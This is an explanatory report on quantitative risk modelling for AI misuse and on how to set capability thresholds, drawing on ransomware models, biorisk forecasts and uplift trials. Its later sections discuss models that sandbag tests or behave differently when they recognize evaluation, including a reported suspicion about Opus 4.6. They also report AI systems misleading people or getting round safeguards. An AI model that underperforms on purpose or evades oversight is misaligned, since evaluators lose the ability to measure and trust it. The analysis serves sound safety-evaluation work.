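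According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI would prefer to calculate risk directly from a model's abilities, but no data connect the two. SaferAI therefore relies on expert judgment, as the NRC does for some reactor risks.

### A ransomware attack in nine steps

SaferAI then built complete risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the full working for one, a ransomware attack on a business with 75 to 250 employees. In the modelled attack, about ten criminals break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's files and encrypt the originals. They then demand money for the decryption key and for not publishing the copies.

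The expected damage per year is the number of such groups, times the attempts each makes, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. To find the chance of success, the analysts estimated nine steps, each on the assumption that the previous one had worked:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break in through the web application | 60 percent |
| Run malicious code | 50 percent |
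| Gain administrator rights | 70 percent |
| Map the network | 85 percent |
| Spread to other machines | 65 percent |
| Collect valuable files | 90 percent |
| Keep control of the malware | 90 percent |
| Copy the files out | 85 percent |
| Encrypt the data | 80 percent |

Multiplying these gives 6.4 percent. With 10 groups, 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the total is:

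10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Some of the inputs combine several guesses. To estimate the number of groups, the analysts started with about 700 criminal teams that use ransomware supplied by others and assumed that 200 of them have around ten members. They multiplied the 200 by the shares they assigned to teams that attack businesses of this size (40 percent), both copy and encrypt files (40 percent), and break in through software flaws (29 percent). That gives about 9, which they rounded to 10. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 groups, and varying this number alone moves the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

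AI changes the inputs, and because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, small improvements compound. If AI made each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to succeed, so that 60 percent became 66 and 90 became 99, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 6.4 to about 15 percent. An expert who overestimates the probability of every step by a tenth will likewise more than double the final estimate.

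SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the ransomware figures. Each had to give 50 estimates, for ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. One expert put an input at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so SaferAI had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.

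The team could compare the human and simulated expert panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave a much larger increase in damage for the human experts than for the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

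The simulated experts' own range was also very wide. With AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, the estimated annual damage from this one kind of attack ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. With AI that could solve the hardest test tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI of that date appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction is an artifact of their giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off the long upper tail of a skewed distribution lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

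Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which a word like "severe" does not allow. This is useful because anyone with better data on ransomware groups can replace the figure of 10 and recalculate the total.

The calculation assumes that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not respond to the new threat. Both assumptions raise the estimate. Leaving out attacks that only partly succeed lowers it, because criminals can extort a company with stolen files alone. SaferAI also mostly chose types of attack that are already common, so a new type would not appear in any of the nine risk models.

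Reactor engineers have the same difficulty with accidents that nobody thought to include in their analysis. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it by sampling the space of possible hazards systematically. Assessors trace chains of cause and effect forward and backward and record their reasoning in a workbook. This should make scenarios harder to overlook, but much of the assessment is still qualitative.

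### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

Biological attacks are too rare to supply figures like those for ransomware, so researchers have asked people to estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

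In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 330. The researchers then asked the panel to suppose that AI models had several further abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median rose to 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 67. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

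The supposition was plausible, because OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most expert virologists on such questions. But the fivefold rise may not be due to AI alone, because a forecaster who imagines models this capable by 2028 may also imagine that other biological tools have improved just as fast.

The panel also had little solid evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had reviewed earlier research and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. Results from Active Site's laboratory trial with novices were not published until 2026.

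The accuracy of the forecasts will be hard to check. If the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 86 percent, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two. Researchers therefore have to judge forecasters on related questions whose answers will be known sooner.

One such question was about the results of Active Site's trial. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, predicted them better than experts in biosecurity or virology did. This is a reason not to rely on specialists alone. It is weaker evidence that superforecasters can tell a risk of 0.3 percent from one of 1.5 percent, because predicting how many students will finish a laboratory task is quite different from estimating the chance of a very rare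 disaster.

After learning the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the agreement may have come from the new evidence, a wish not to stand out, or both.

The answers from the two exercises are hard to reconcile. In the first, a list of hypothetical abilities raised the median risk estimate fivefold. In the second, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the risk, even though success in a laboratory should be more alarming than success on a test. Unless the second group had already counted the test abilities in its starting estimate, at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

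### Incidents without a denominator

Aviation regulators can calculate an accident rate by dividing accidents by flight hours. AI incident reports are increasing, but there is seldom a comparable measure of use to divide them by.

The most detailed cases come from developers' investigations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations within a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign.

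One such case refutes the claim that AI cannot run most of an attack, but it does not show how often this happens. A developer can see only the misuse of its own models that its monitoring catches. Criminals who run a freely available model on their own computers may never appear in any developer's report.

Trends in the number of reports are even harder to interpret. According to *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions*, a study that the UK AI Security Institute paid for found that reports of AI systems misleading people or getting around safeguards rose fivefold from late 2025 to early 2026. The number of reports depends on three things:

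reports = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents that people report

A fivefold rise in incident reports would mean that incidents per task had risen by only a quarter if people had also given AI systems twice as many tasks and become twice as likely to report a problem. If the number of tasks had stayed the same and people had stopped reporting familiar problems, incidents per task would have risen more than fivefold.

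The estimated success rate of cyberattacks depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues cite one source that counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 and another that counted about 2,500 attacks in the first three months of 2025. Scaling the second count to a full year and ignoring the difference in years gives roughly one successful attack for every 50,000 attempts, compared with one in 16 in SaferAI's risk model. The larger count probably includes every malicious email or automated scan.

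Criminals rarely reveal their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. SaferAI therefore based one of its estimates of attempted attacks on the number of known successes divided by an assumed success rate of 10 percent. Developers, by contrast, can count the tasks their own models perform, so they could publish incidents per million tasks, along with an estimate of how many incidents their monitoring misses.

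Incidents can expose gaps in the tests even when their rate is unknown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

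OpenAI points out that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action in one step out of 10,000 on average. The chance of seeing at least one such action is only 0.2 percent in a test of 20 steps, but 63 percent in a task of 10,000 steps. A short test can therefore make a model look much safer than it will be in long-running use.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

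Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates despite their weaknesses. First, someone sets a limit on acceptable risk, preferably a regulator, since regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that choice. Analysts then work out which AI abilities would bring the risk to that limit. Companies base everyday decisions mainly on whether a model has those abilities, because abilities are easier to measure reliably than risk. If risk estimates improve, companies can use the risk limit more directly.

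SaferAI's pilot supplies enough numbers to try this. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model must not increase the damage from targeted malware attacks on large companies by more than half. If AI affects only the malware step, the damage is proportional to that step's chance of success, which may rise to at most:

25 percent × 1.5 = 37.5 percent

The experts' estimate of 30 to 35 percent for the models of early 2025 is within the limit, but their estimate of 40 to 65 percent for a model that solves the hardest puzzles is above it. The capability threshold should therefore lie between puzzles that take the fastest human team 32 minutes and those that take 330 minutes.

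The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI also attracted 20 percent more attackers, the limit would allow the malware step to rise only to about 31 percent, and the models of early 2025 might already have been over it. A company that picks a capability threshold without such a calculation faces the same uncertainties but makes them harder for others to see.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want probabilities to play a larger role. They object that developers treat cyber thresholds as yes-or-no cutoffs and define them with words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They found a few exceptions that use numbers. One, from the AI developer Magic, is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed another, a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped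 it.

Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities and shows how the probability of each depends on the others. They illustrate it with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. In one experiment they cite, an automated AI system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54 percent clicked on the link in the message. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages had a click rate of 12 percent.

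A very small network might contain only the share of phishing messages that AI writes and the click rate. If AI writes 30 percent of them, the overall click rate is:

0.3 × 54 percent + 0.7 × 12 percent ≈ 25 percent

If new evidence shows that AI writes 80 percent of the messages, the estimate rises to about 46 percent. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If AI writes 30 percent of the messages, someone who clicks has a 66 percent chance of having received an AI-written one.

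In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every inbox had a filter that good, fewer than 1 percent of messages would lead to a click, even when AI wrote 30 percent of them. The same AI ability can therefore pose very different levels of risk depending on the defenses in place, which a capability threshold alone does not reflect.

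Jackson and colleagues concede much of the objection that a Bayesian network built from guesses only produces a more elaborate guess. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing, that experts disagree about how serious the threats are, and that industry reports may exaggerate dangers to increase demand. But they reply that analysts already use Bayesian networks where data are scarce, as with ship collisions and chains of accidents in industrial plants. They also argue that a range of probabilities avoids the false precision of a single score, and that the builders of a network have to spell out what would have to happen for a disaster to occur.

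Ships and industrial plants change slowly, but a network for AI could be out of date within months. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents such as the 2025 extortion campaign. This would be a useful test, but it is easier to predict that something will happen than how often. Without denominators, nobody can check a predicted frequency.

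They do not propose a numerical limit, and they think society should choose what level of risk is intolerable, rather than leaving it to statistics. For now, the approach of Koessler and colleagues makes better use of the available evidence. Estimates that vary by a factor of ten can show which assumptions matter most and roughly where to set a capability threshold, but they are too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

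### When a model does worse than it can

A risk estimate based on a test score also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A score is already only a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompts or tools might raise it. If a model covertly underperforms, its score falls further below its ability, and evaluators are less likely to notice the gap.

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks when evaluators describe the work as routine security testing, but only 12 percent when they describe it as a test of dangerous abilities. The model would exceed a 15 percent threshold only under the first description.

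If the model openly refused some of the tasks, evaluators would know that they had not measured its ability. A half-hearted attempt is harder to detect because it looks the same as a failure caused by lack of ability.

A longer test would narrow the random error around 12 percent without moving the estimate toward 20, much as a larger study of radiation workers does not remove the effect of smoking. The underestimate would also lower the risk estimate. In SaferAI's pilot, an expert who is told that a model can solve only 42-minute puzzles, when it could solve 244-minute ones, will give the criminals too low a chance of success.

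Models that recognize tests create a similar problem for measurements of behavior. If a model avoids deception only when it detects a test, the test will underestimate how often it deceives people in ordinary use. Monitoring ordinary use is one way to check for this, although monitors can also miss deception.

Another check is to use matched tasks, which are described differently but are equally difficult. If the scores differ, the cautious choice is to base the risk estimate on the highest one. This corrects only for differences the evaluators thought to test, and a model that performed equally far below its ability under every description would show no gap.

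## What an empirically derived AI threshold would require

For some kinds of misuse, AI developers could derive a threshold much as toxicologists derive a chemical limit. This would require trials of several models on one task, a common scale for the models' ability, and allowances for whatever the trials leave out. Parts of all three exist, but no developer appears to have combined them.

### A worked example

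All the numbers in this example are invented. The risk is that AI helps inexperienced criminals break into companies. The endpoint is that a volunteer with basic computing skills takes over a simulated company network within a week.

Researchers run four trials, each with a different model and 200 volunteers. Another 200 people have only the internet. None of them succeeds, so every success with a model counts as extra:

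| Model's capability score | Volunteers who succeed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 of 200 |
| 50 | 3 of 200 |
| 60 | 11 of 200 |
| 70 | 39 of 200 |

The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to these results:

P(s) = 1 / (1 + e^((80.5 − s) / 7.3))

Here P(s) is the share of volunteers who succeed with a model that scores s. The curve reaches 50 percent at a score of 80.5, and the 7.3 sets how gradually it rises. If the researchers decide that an extra success rate of 5 percent is the most they will allow, the corresponding score is:

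80.5 − 7.3 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 59

This is the equivalent of a benchmark dose. To find its lower confidence bound, the researchers refit the curve, as in Crump's method, and get about 56.

A toxicologist would now divide by an uncertainty factor. That makes no sense for a capability score, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing about the models, but it would change the effect of dividing by 10. The researchers therefore add or subtract points:

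| Allowance | Points |
|---|---|
| Criminals find better prompts and tools than the volunteers had | −4 |
| Some criminals are more skilled than the volunteers | −5 |
| Real networks have staff who respond to an attack | +3 |
| The model improves by a point a month, and the next test is six months away | −6 |

56 − 4 − 5 + 3 − 6 = 44

The developer would add safeguards to any model that scores 44 or more.

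It still has to check this against a risk threshold. Suppose that a regulator allows AI to add at most $20 million a year to the damage from such break-ins, that 2,000 inexperienced criminals attempt one each year, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. An extra success rate of 5 percent would then cause:

2,000 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million

The threshold fails the check because it assumed an extra success rate of 5 percent, while the regulator's limit allows only 2 percent. The 5 percent figure was customary, with no argument behind it, and would have permitted two and a half times the damage the limit allows. At 2 percent, the lower bound is 47, and the same allowances bring the final threshold down to 35. It is better to start from the risk threshold and work back to the score, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

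### Changing one judgment at a time

Each row below makes one change to the original calculation, which gave 44:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Allow 2 percent extra success instead of 5 | 35 |
| Run trials a quarter of the size, with the same success rates | 40 |
| Treat the simulated network as fully realistic | 41 |
| Use the central estimate instead of the lower bound | 47 |
| Test every three months instead of six | 47 |
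| Make no allowance for more skilled users | 49 |

The strictest and loosest thresholds are 14 points apart, or 14 months of progress at the invented rate. Deciding how much extra success to allow changes the threshold most, and no trial can settle that decision. Smaller trials make the threshold stricter, as they do for a benchmark dose.

Adding up the allowances also assumes that they do not overlap. Skilled users may be the ones who find the better prompts, so the calculation could subtract part of the same gain twice.

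### Can the allowances be measured?

Toxicologists used the factor of 100 for decades before Renwick compared its parts with data. For AI, some measurements already exist, though mostly from harmless tasks.

#### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and some simple hacking. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised the success rate from 5 to 30 percent. METR then tried better prompts, more tools, and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. This suggests that outsiders may find it hard to add much to a model that its developer has already trained well, although METR expected much more room for improvement.

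Later results conflict. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose agent software with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that models scored significantly higher on that coding test after a February 2026 upgrade. The upgrade changed the agent software, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process, so nobody can tell which changes raised the scores.

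The computing budget may matter more than the tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models attacked a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A developer can avoid guessing at the budget by testing at the largest one a criminal could plausibly afford.

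To compare such gains with one another, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. This common unit would let a developer convert a gain into points. If ten times the compute were worth 6 points on the invented scale, a fivefold gain would be worth

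6 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 4 points

and a twentyfold gain about 8.

#### Users, realism and progress

The allowance for skilled users has the least evidence behind it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers vary how familiar volunteers are with the model, what tools they have and how often they can practice. Adding a group of trained users to each trial would replace the invented 5 points with a measured value.

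The best figure for realism comes from programming. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 pieces of code that AI models had written to fix real problems. They would have rejected about half of the code that had passed the automated tests. The reviewers were also inconsistent, accepting only 68 percent of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the reviewers than by the automated tests.

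A developer could not apply those 24 points directly to hacking, because the reviewers often objected to poor style, which would not matter to a criminal whose malware works. In biology, models helped novices much more on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But the two studies used different tasks, so a developer could not use the ratio between their results as an adjustment factor either.

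Progress between tests is hard to predict, though easy to measure afterward. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in late 2025, so a six-month margin based on the older trend would have lasted little more than three months.

Developers have offered few numerical margins to compare with these data. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, based on the EU's Code of Practice, calls for "appropriate safety margins", which each developer has to quantify.

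### How close existing data come to a curve

Vaccaro and colleagues propose almost the same method as in the worked example. Researchers would use completed trials to work out how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run another trial as a spot check, or when the estimate passed a set level.

The data for this hardly exist. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks, and several did not even state how many people took part. The closest thing to a curve comes from a task in which Anthropic asked people to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus:

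| Model | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

Anthropic had registered an uplift of 2 in advance as a warning sign. The 1.97 is unrelated to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which is also 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise toward 2 and the later dip with Opus 4.6 could be chance. They add that Opus 4.6 may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

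Better curves would need larger trials. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, instead of the usual 80 percent. If 5 percent of people succeed without a model, detecting a fivefold uplift with that probability takes about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Active Site's groups, while detecting a 2.8-fold uplift takes about 270 per group.

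### A proposed trigger for hacking

Anterola and colleagues have published the most detailed attempt at an AI threshold that several companies could share. For hacking, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance.

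No model had done so before 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A shared trigger would have applied to both models, but OpenAI's framework classed GPT-5.5 as High and required safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they chose, one success always puts the bound above zero, so the requirement has no effect. A cautious rule would also use the upper bound instead, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A rule modeled on the benchmark dose would count a model as below the threshold only if enough failed attempts had ruled out a stated success rate. By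 the rule of three, ruling out 5 percent takes about 60 failures in a row.

They also estimated the harm in dollars but chose not to base the trigger on it. On their assumptions, giving the public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what open access would give them. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and their starting figure for total cybercrime damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what an auditor should measure, such as how often people with false identities get through a developer's checks.

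### Does AI have a dose?

A milligram means the same in every laboratory, but nobody can weigh an AI model's ability. The usual substitute is a statistical scale based on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, places models and tests on one scale with the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the worked example. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 percent on it.

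The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this kind of method. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to them, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler statistical model to an open collection of test results and ranked 74 AI models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match).

Scales can agree with each other without measuring ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the single factor behind benchmark scores in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. Such a score could still be used to set a threshold if it predicts how much volunteers gain. If small models became much more helpful than their scores predicted, researchers would notice because the trial results for those models would lie well above the fitted curve.

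A single scale may still not be enough. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at writing working attacks but less clearly ahead at discovering flaws. A developer worried about hacking should therefore use a scale based on hacking tests, and perhaps a separate one for each of these skills.

The scores are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Toxicologists usually know their doses far more precisely. Radiation researchers also had to estimate doses, but they obtained useful slopes by studying very large numbers of people.

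### Attackers adapt

Criminals look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, whereas a chemical does not become more toxic because a regulator has set a limit for it. Criminals can also improve a model cheaply, since Davidson and colleagues found that further training to add a new skill typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. An allowance measured today cannot account for techniques invented later.

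Defenders also adapt, but a trial on a fixed simulated network doesn't measure this. Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion leaves out any benefit of AI for defense. If AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Nobody can predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more, so each threshold should be temporary and checked against actual incidents. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can tighten safeguards later. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run and modify it and the release can't be undone, so the threshold needs a larger margin from the start.

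### Disasters that nobody can sample

No trial can include a mass-casualty attack, and too few have occurred to estimate how often they happen. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a biological threshold with the method used for hacking and concluded that they could not. The calculation requires the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, and researchers have observed none of these for sophisticated biological attacks.

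Reactor engineers faced much the same problem and answered it by estimating each step of an accident separately. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. They note that a chain is easy to misjudge if some stages offer alternatives. If a stage has three independent routes and each works 10 percent of the time, someone who can try all three succeeds with probability:

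1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

An analyst who counted only one route would estimate the chance of completing the whole chain at little more than a third of its true value.

Under one proposal for a biological threshold, once the data exist, experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to show the range of possible results. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the increase in overall success passed a set ratio, such as 2, and if the improvement came in the stages that need materials or hands-on skill. AI's help with planning would not be enough by itself, because the later stages would still stop most people.

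This plan is reasonable, but it would produce an estimate like those made for reactors, not a dose-response curve. Reactor engineers can test their pumps and compare their predictions with thousands of reactor-years of operation. Experts' guesses about biological attacks can't be checked in these ways, so the resulting number would deserve less trust than a core damage frequency.

### Loss of control

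Nobody can safely let an AI system escape human control to measure how often it happens. Researchers can test models in closed environments, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the results may not apply to more capable systems. Pain studies can use slight pain on a forearm as an endpoint, but AI research has no agreed equivalent short of the disaster itself.

The usual alternative is to watch for something that would make loss of control more likely. Anterola and colleagues do this for automated AI research. They would trigger the threshold when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, three months at that pace would bring

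9^(5 × 0.25) ≈ 16

times as much effective computing power, compared with about 1.7 times in three normal months. By the time anyone could confirm that the threshold had been met, fifteen months' worth of progress would have taken place.

Anterola and colleagues based the number on companies' thresholds rather than on evidence of harm. They compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and took the loosest reading that fits all three. This makes the number easy for companies to accept, but it repeats the problem Roach and Rappaport criticized in workplace chemical limits, which seemed to follow what industry could already achieve. Anthropic's factor of 2 would give an earlier warning.

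### Models change faster than studies finish

Developers released four leading models during Active Site's eight-week trial, according to METR. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 technical report, warns that an assessment against a threshold can become obsolete within months as models change.

This objection is weaker against a threshold than against a verdict on a particular model. The threshold lies at the low end of the curve, where models are only starting to help, so researchers can locate it with older and weaker models. New models do not change those results. The meaning of a given score can still change, for example because people have learned to hand more of the work to AI. The six-monthly trials that GovAI recommends could check for this, but that schedule is acceptable only if developers can tighten safeguards after release and the danger in the months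 between trials is small.

Cost is not a major obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions. Most of the expense is fixed, so adding a second model to a trial adds relatively little to the cost. Including an older model in each trial would show whether the curve had moved.

### Which risks suit which method

The objections apply to different risks, which is a reason not to use one method for all of them:

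| Risk | What researchers can measure | Suitable basis for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Novices hacking, committing fraud or doing basic laboratory work | Success on a safe stand-in task, with and without AI | Dose-response curve |
| Mass-casualty biological attacks; attacks that shut down power or water systems | Success at some of the steps | Step-by-step estimate, as for reactors, with wide margins |
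| Loss of control; runaway acceleration of AI research | Warning signs, such as the pace of progress or deception in tests | Neither; a trigger for precautions, set by judgment |

Risks can move between rows. For example, when a model can complete a hacking task alone, researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times and get a much more precise curve. A number in the third row can still be useful if everyone understands that it marks where a developer has promised to act, and that the danger below it may not be small.

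### What developers could adopt now

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These companies could make their thresholds much easier to check without waiting for better science. Some researchers and companies already do part of what this requires.

#### A named endpoint

Amazon has gone furthest in defining what counts in its trials. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, considered only plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They also limited how much education volunteers could have. For biology, the minimum was one completed college course in a relevant subject and the maximum was an unfinished degree.

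One group planned with only a search engine, a second had the model from the start, and a third received the model on the second day to improve plans it had already written. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, so testing the quality of the model's answers alone would not have shown whether it improved people's plans.

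The threshold still needs a number for the amount of uplift. Stelling and colleagues criticized a company framework for promising to act on "material uplift" without defining how much that is. Gupta and colleagues define it as an effect that is statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful. Requiring statistical significance again gives companies an incentive to run small studies, which are less likely to detect a real effect.

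#### A published reason

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a threshold of 41.3 percent for troubleshooting biological procedures and explains that this is the average of human experts' error rates on two existing tests. Readers can check and dispute this calculation, unlike the analysis behind Anthropic's 2.8. An obvious objection is that matching experts on test questions does not correspond to a known level of danger, as Active Site's laboratory results suggest.

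#### Open data and independent replication

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine evaluations and found published data for only one, OpenAI's 2024 trial. Developers have a good reason to withhold plans for weapons, but they could usually release anonymous scores, group sizes and times. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep the sensitive material in secure archives and review study plans before trials begin. Active Site registered its plan in advance, so readers could see which analyses it added later.

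Replication matters even for automated tests. In an April report from the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the simulated company network, and in a later evaluation it succeeded in 6. Chance could easily explain the difference, but a 50 percent threshold would have fallen between the two results. Anterola and colleagues note that nobody outside the institute has yet replicated its series of results on that network. Researchers discovered the disagreement between Mainz and Magdeburg over pressure on the skin only because a second laboratory repeated the measurements with the same kind of plunger.

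#### A date for revision

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so developers can change thresholds quickly. But a company that chooses when to revise a threshold can do so just as one of its models approaches it. Setting the review date in advance would make that harder, and would also prevent a provisional number from becoming permanent by default, as the factor of 100 did. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that nine of the twelve company policies already say how often to test models. Those policies could add a date for reviewing the threshold itself in one more sentence.
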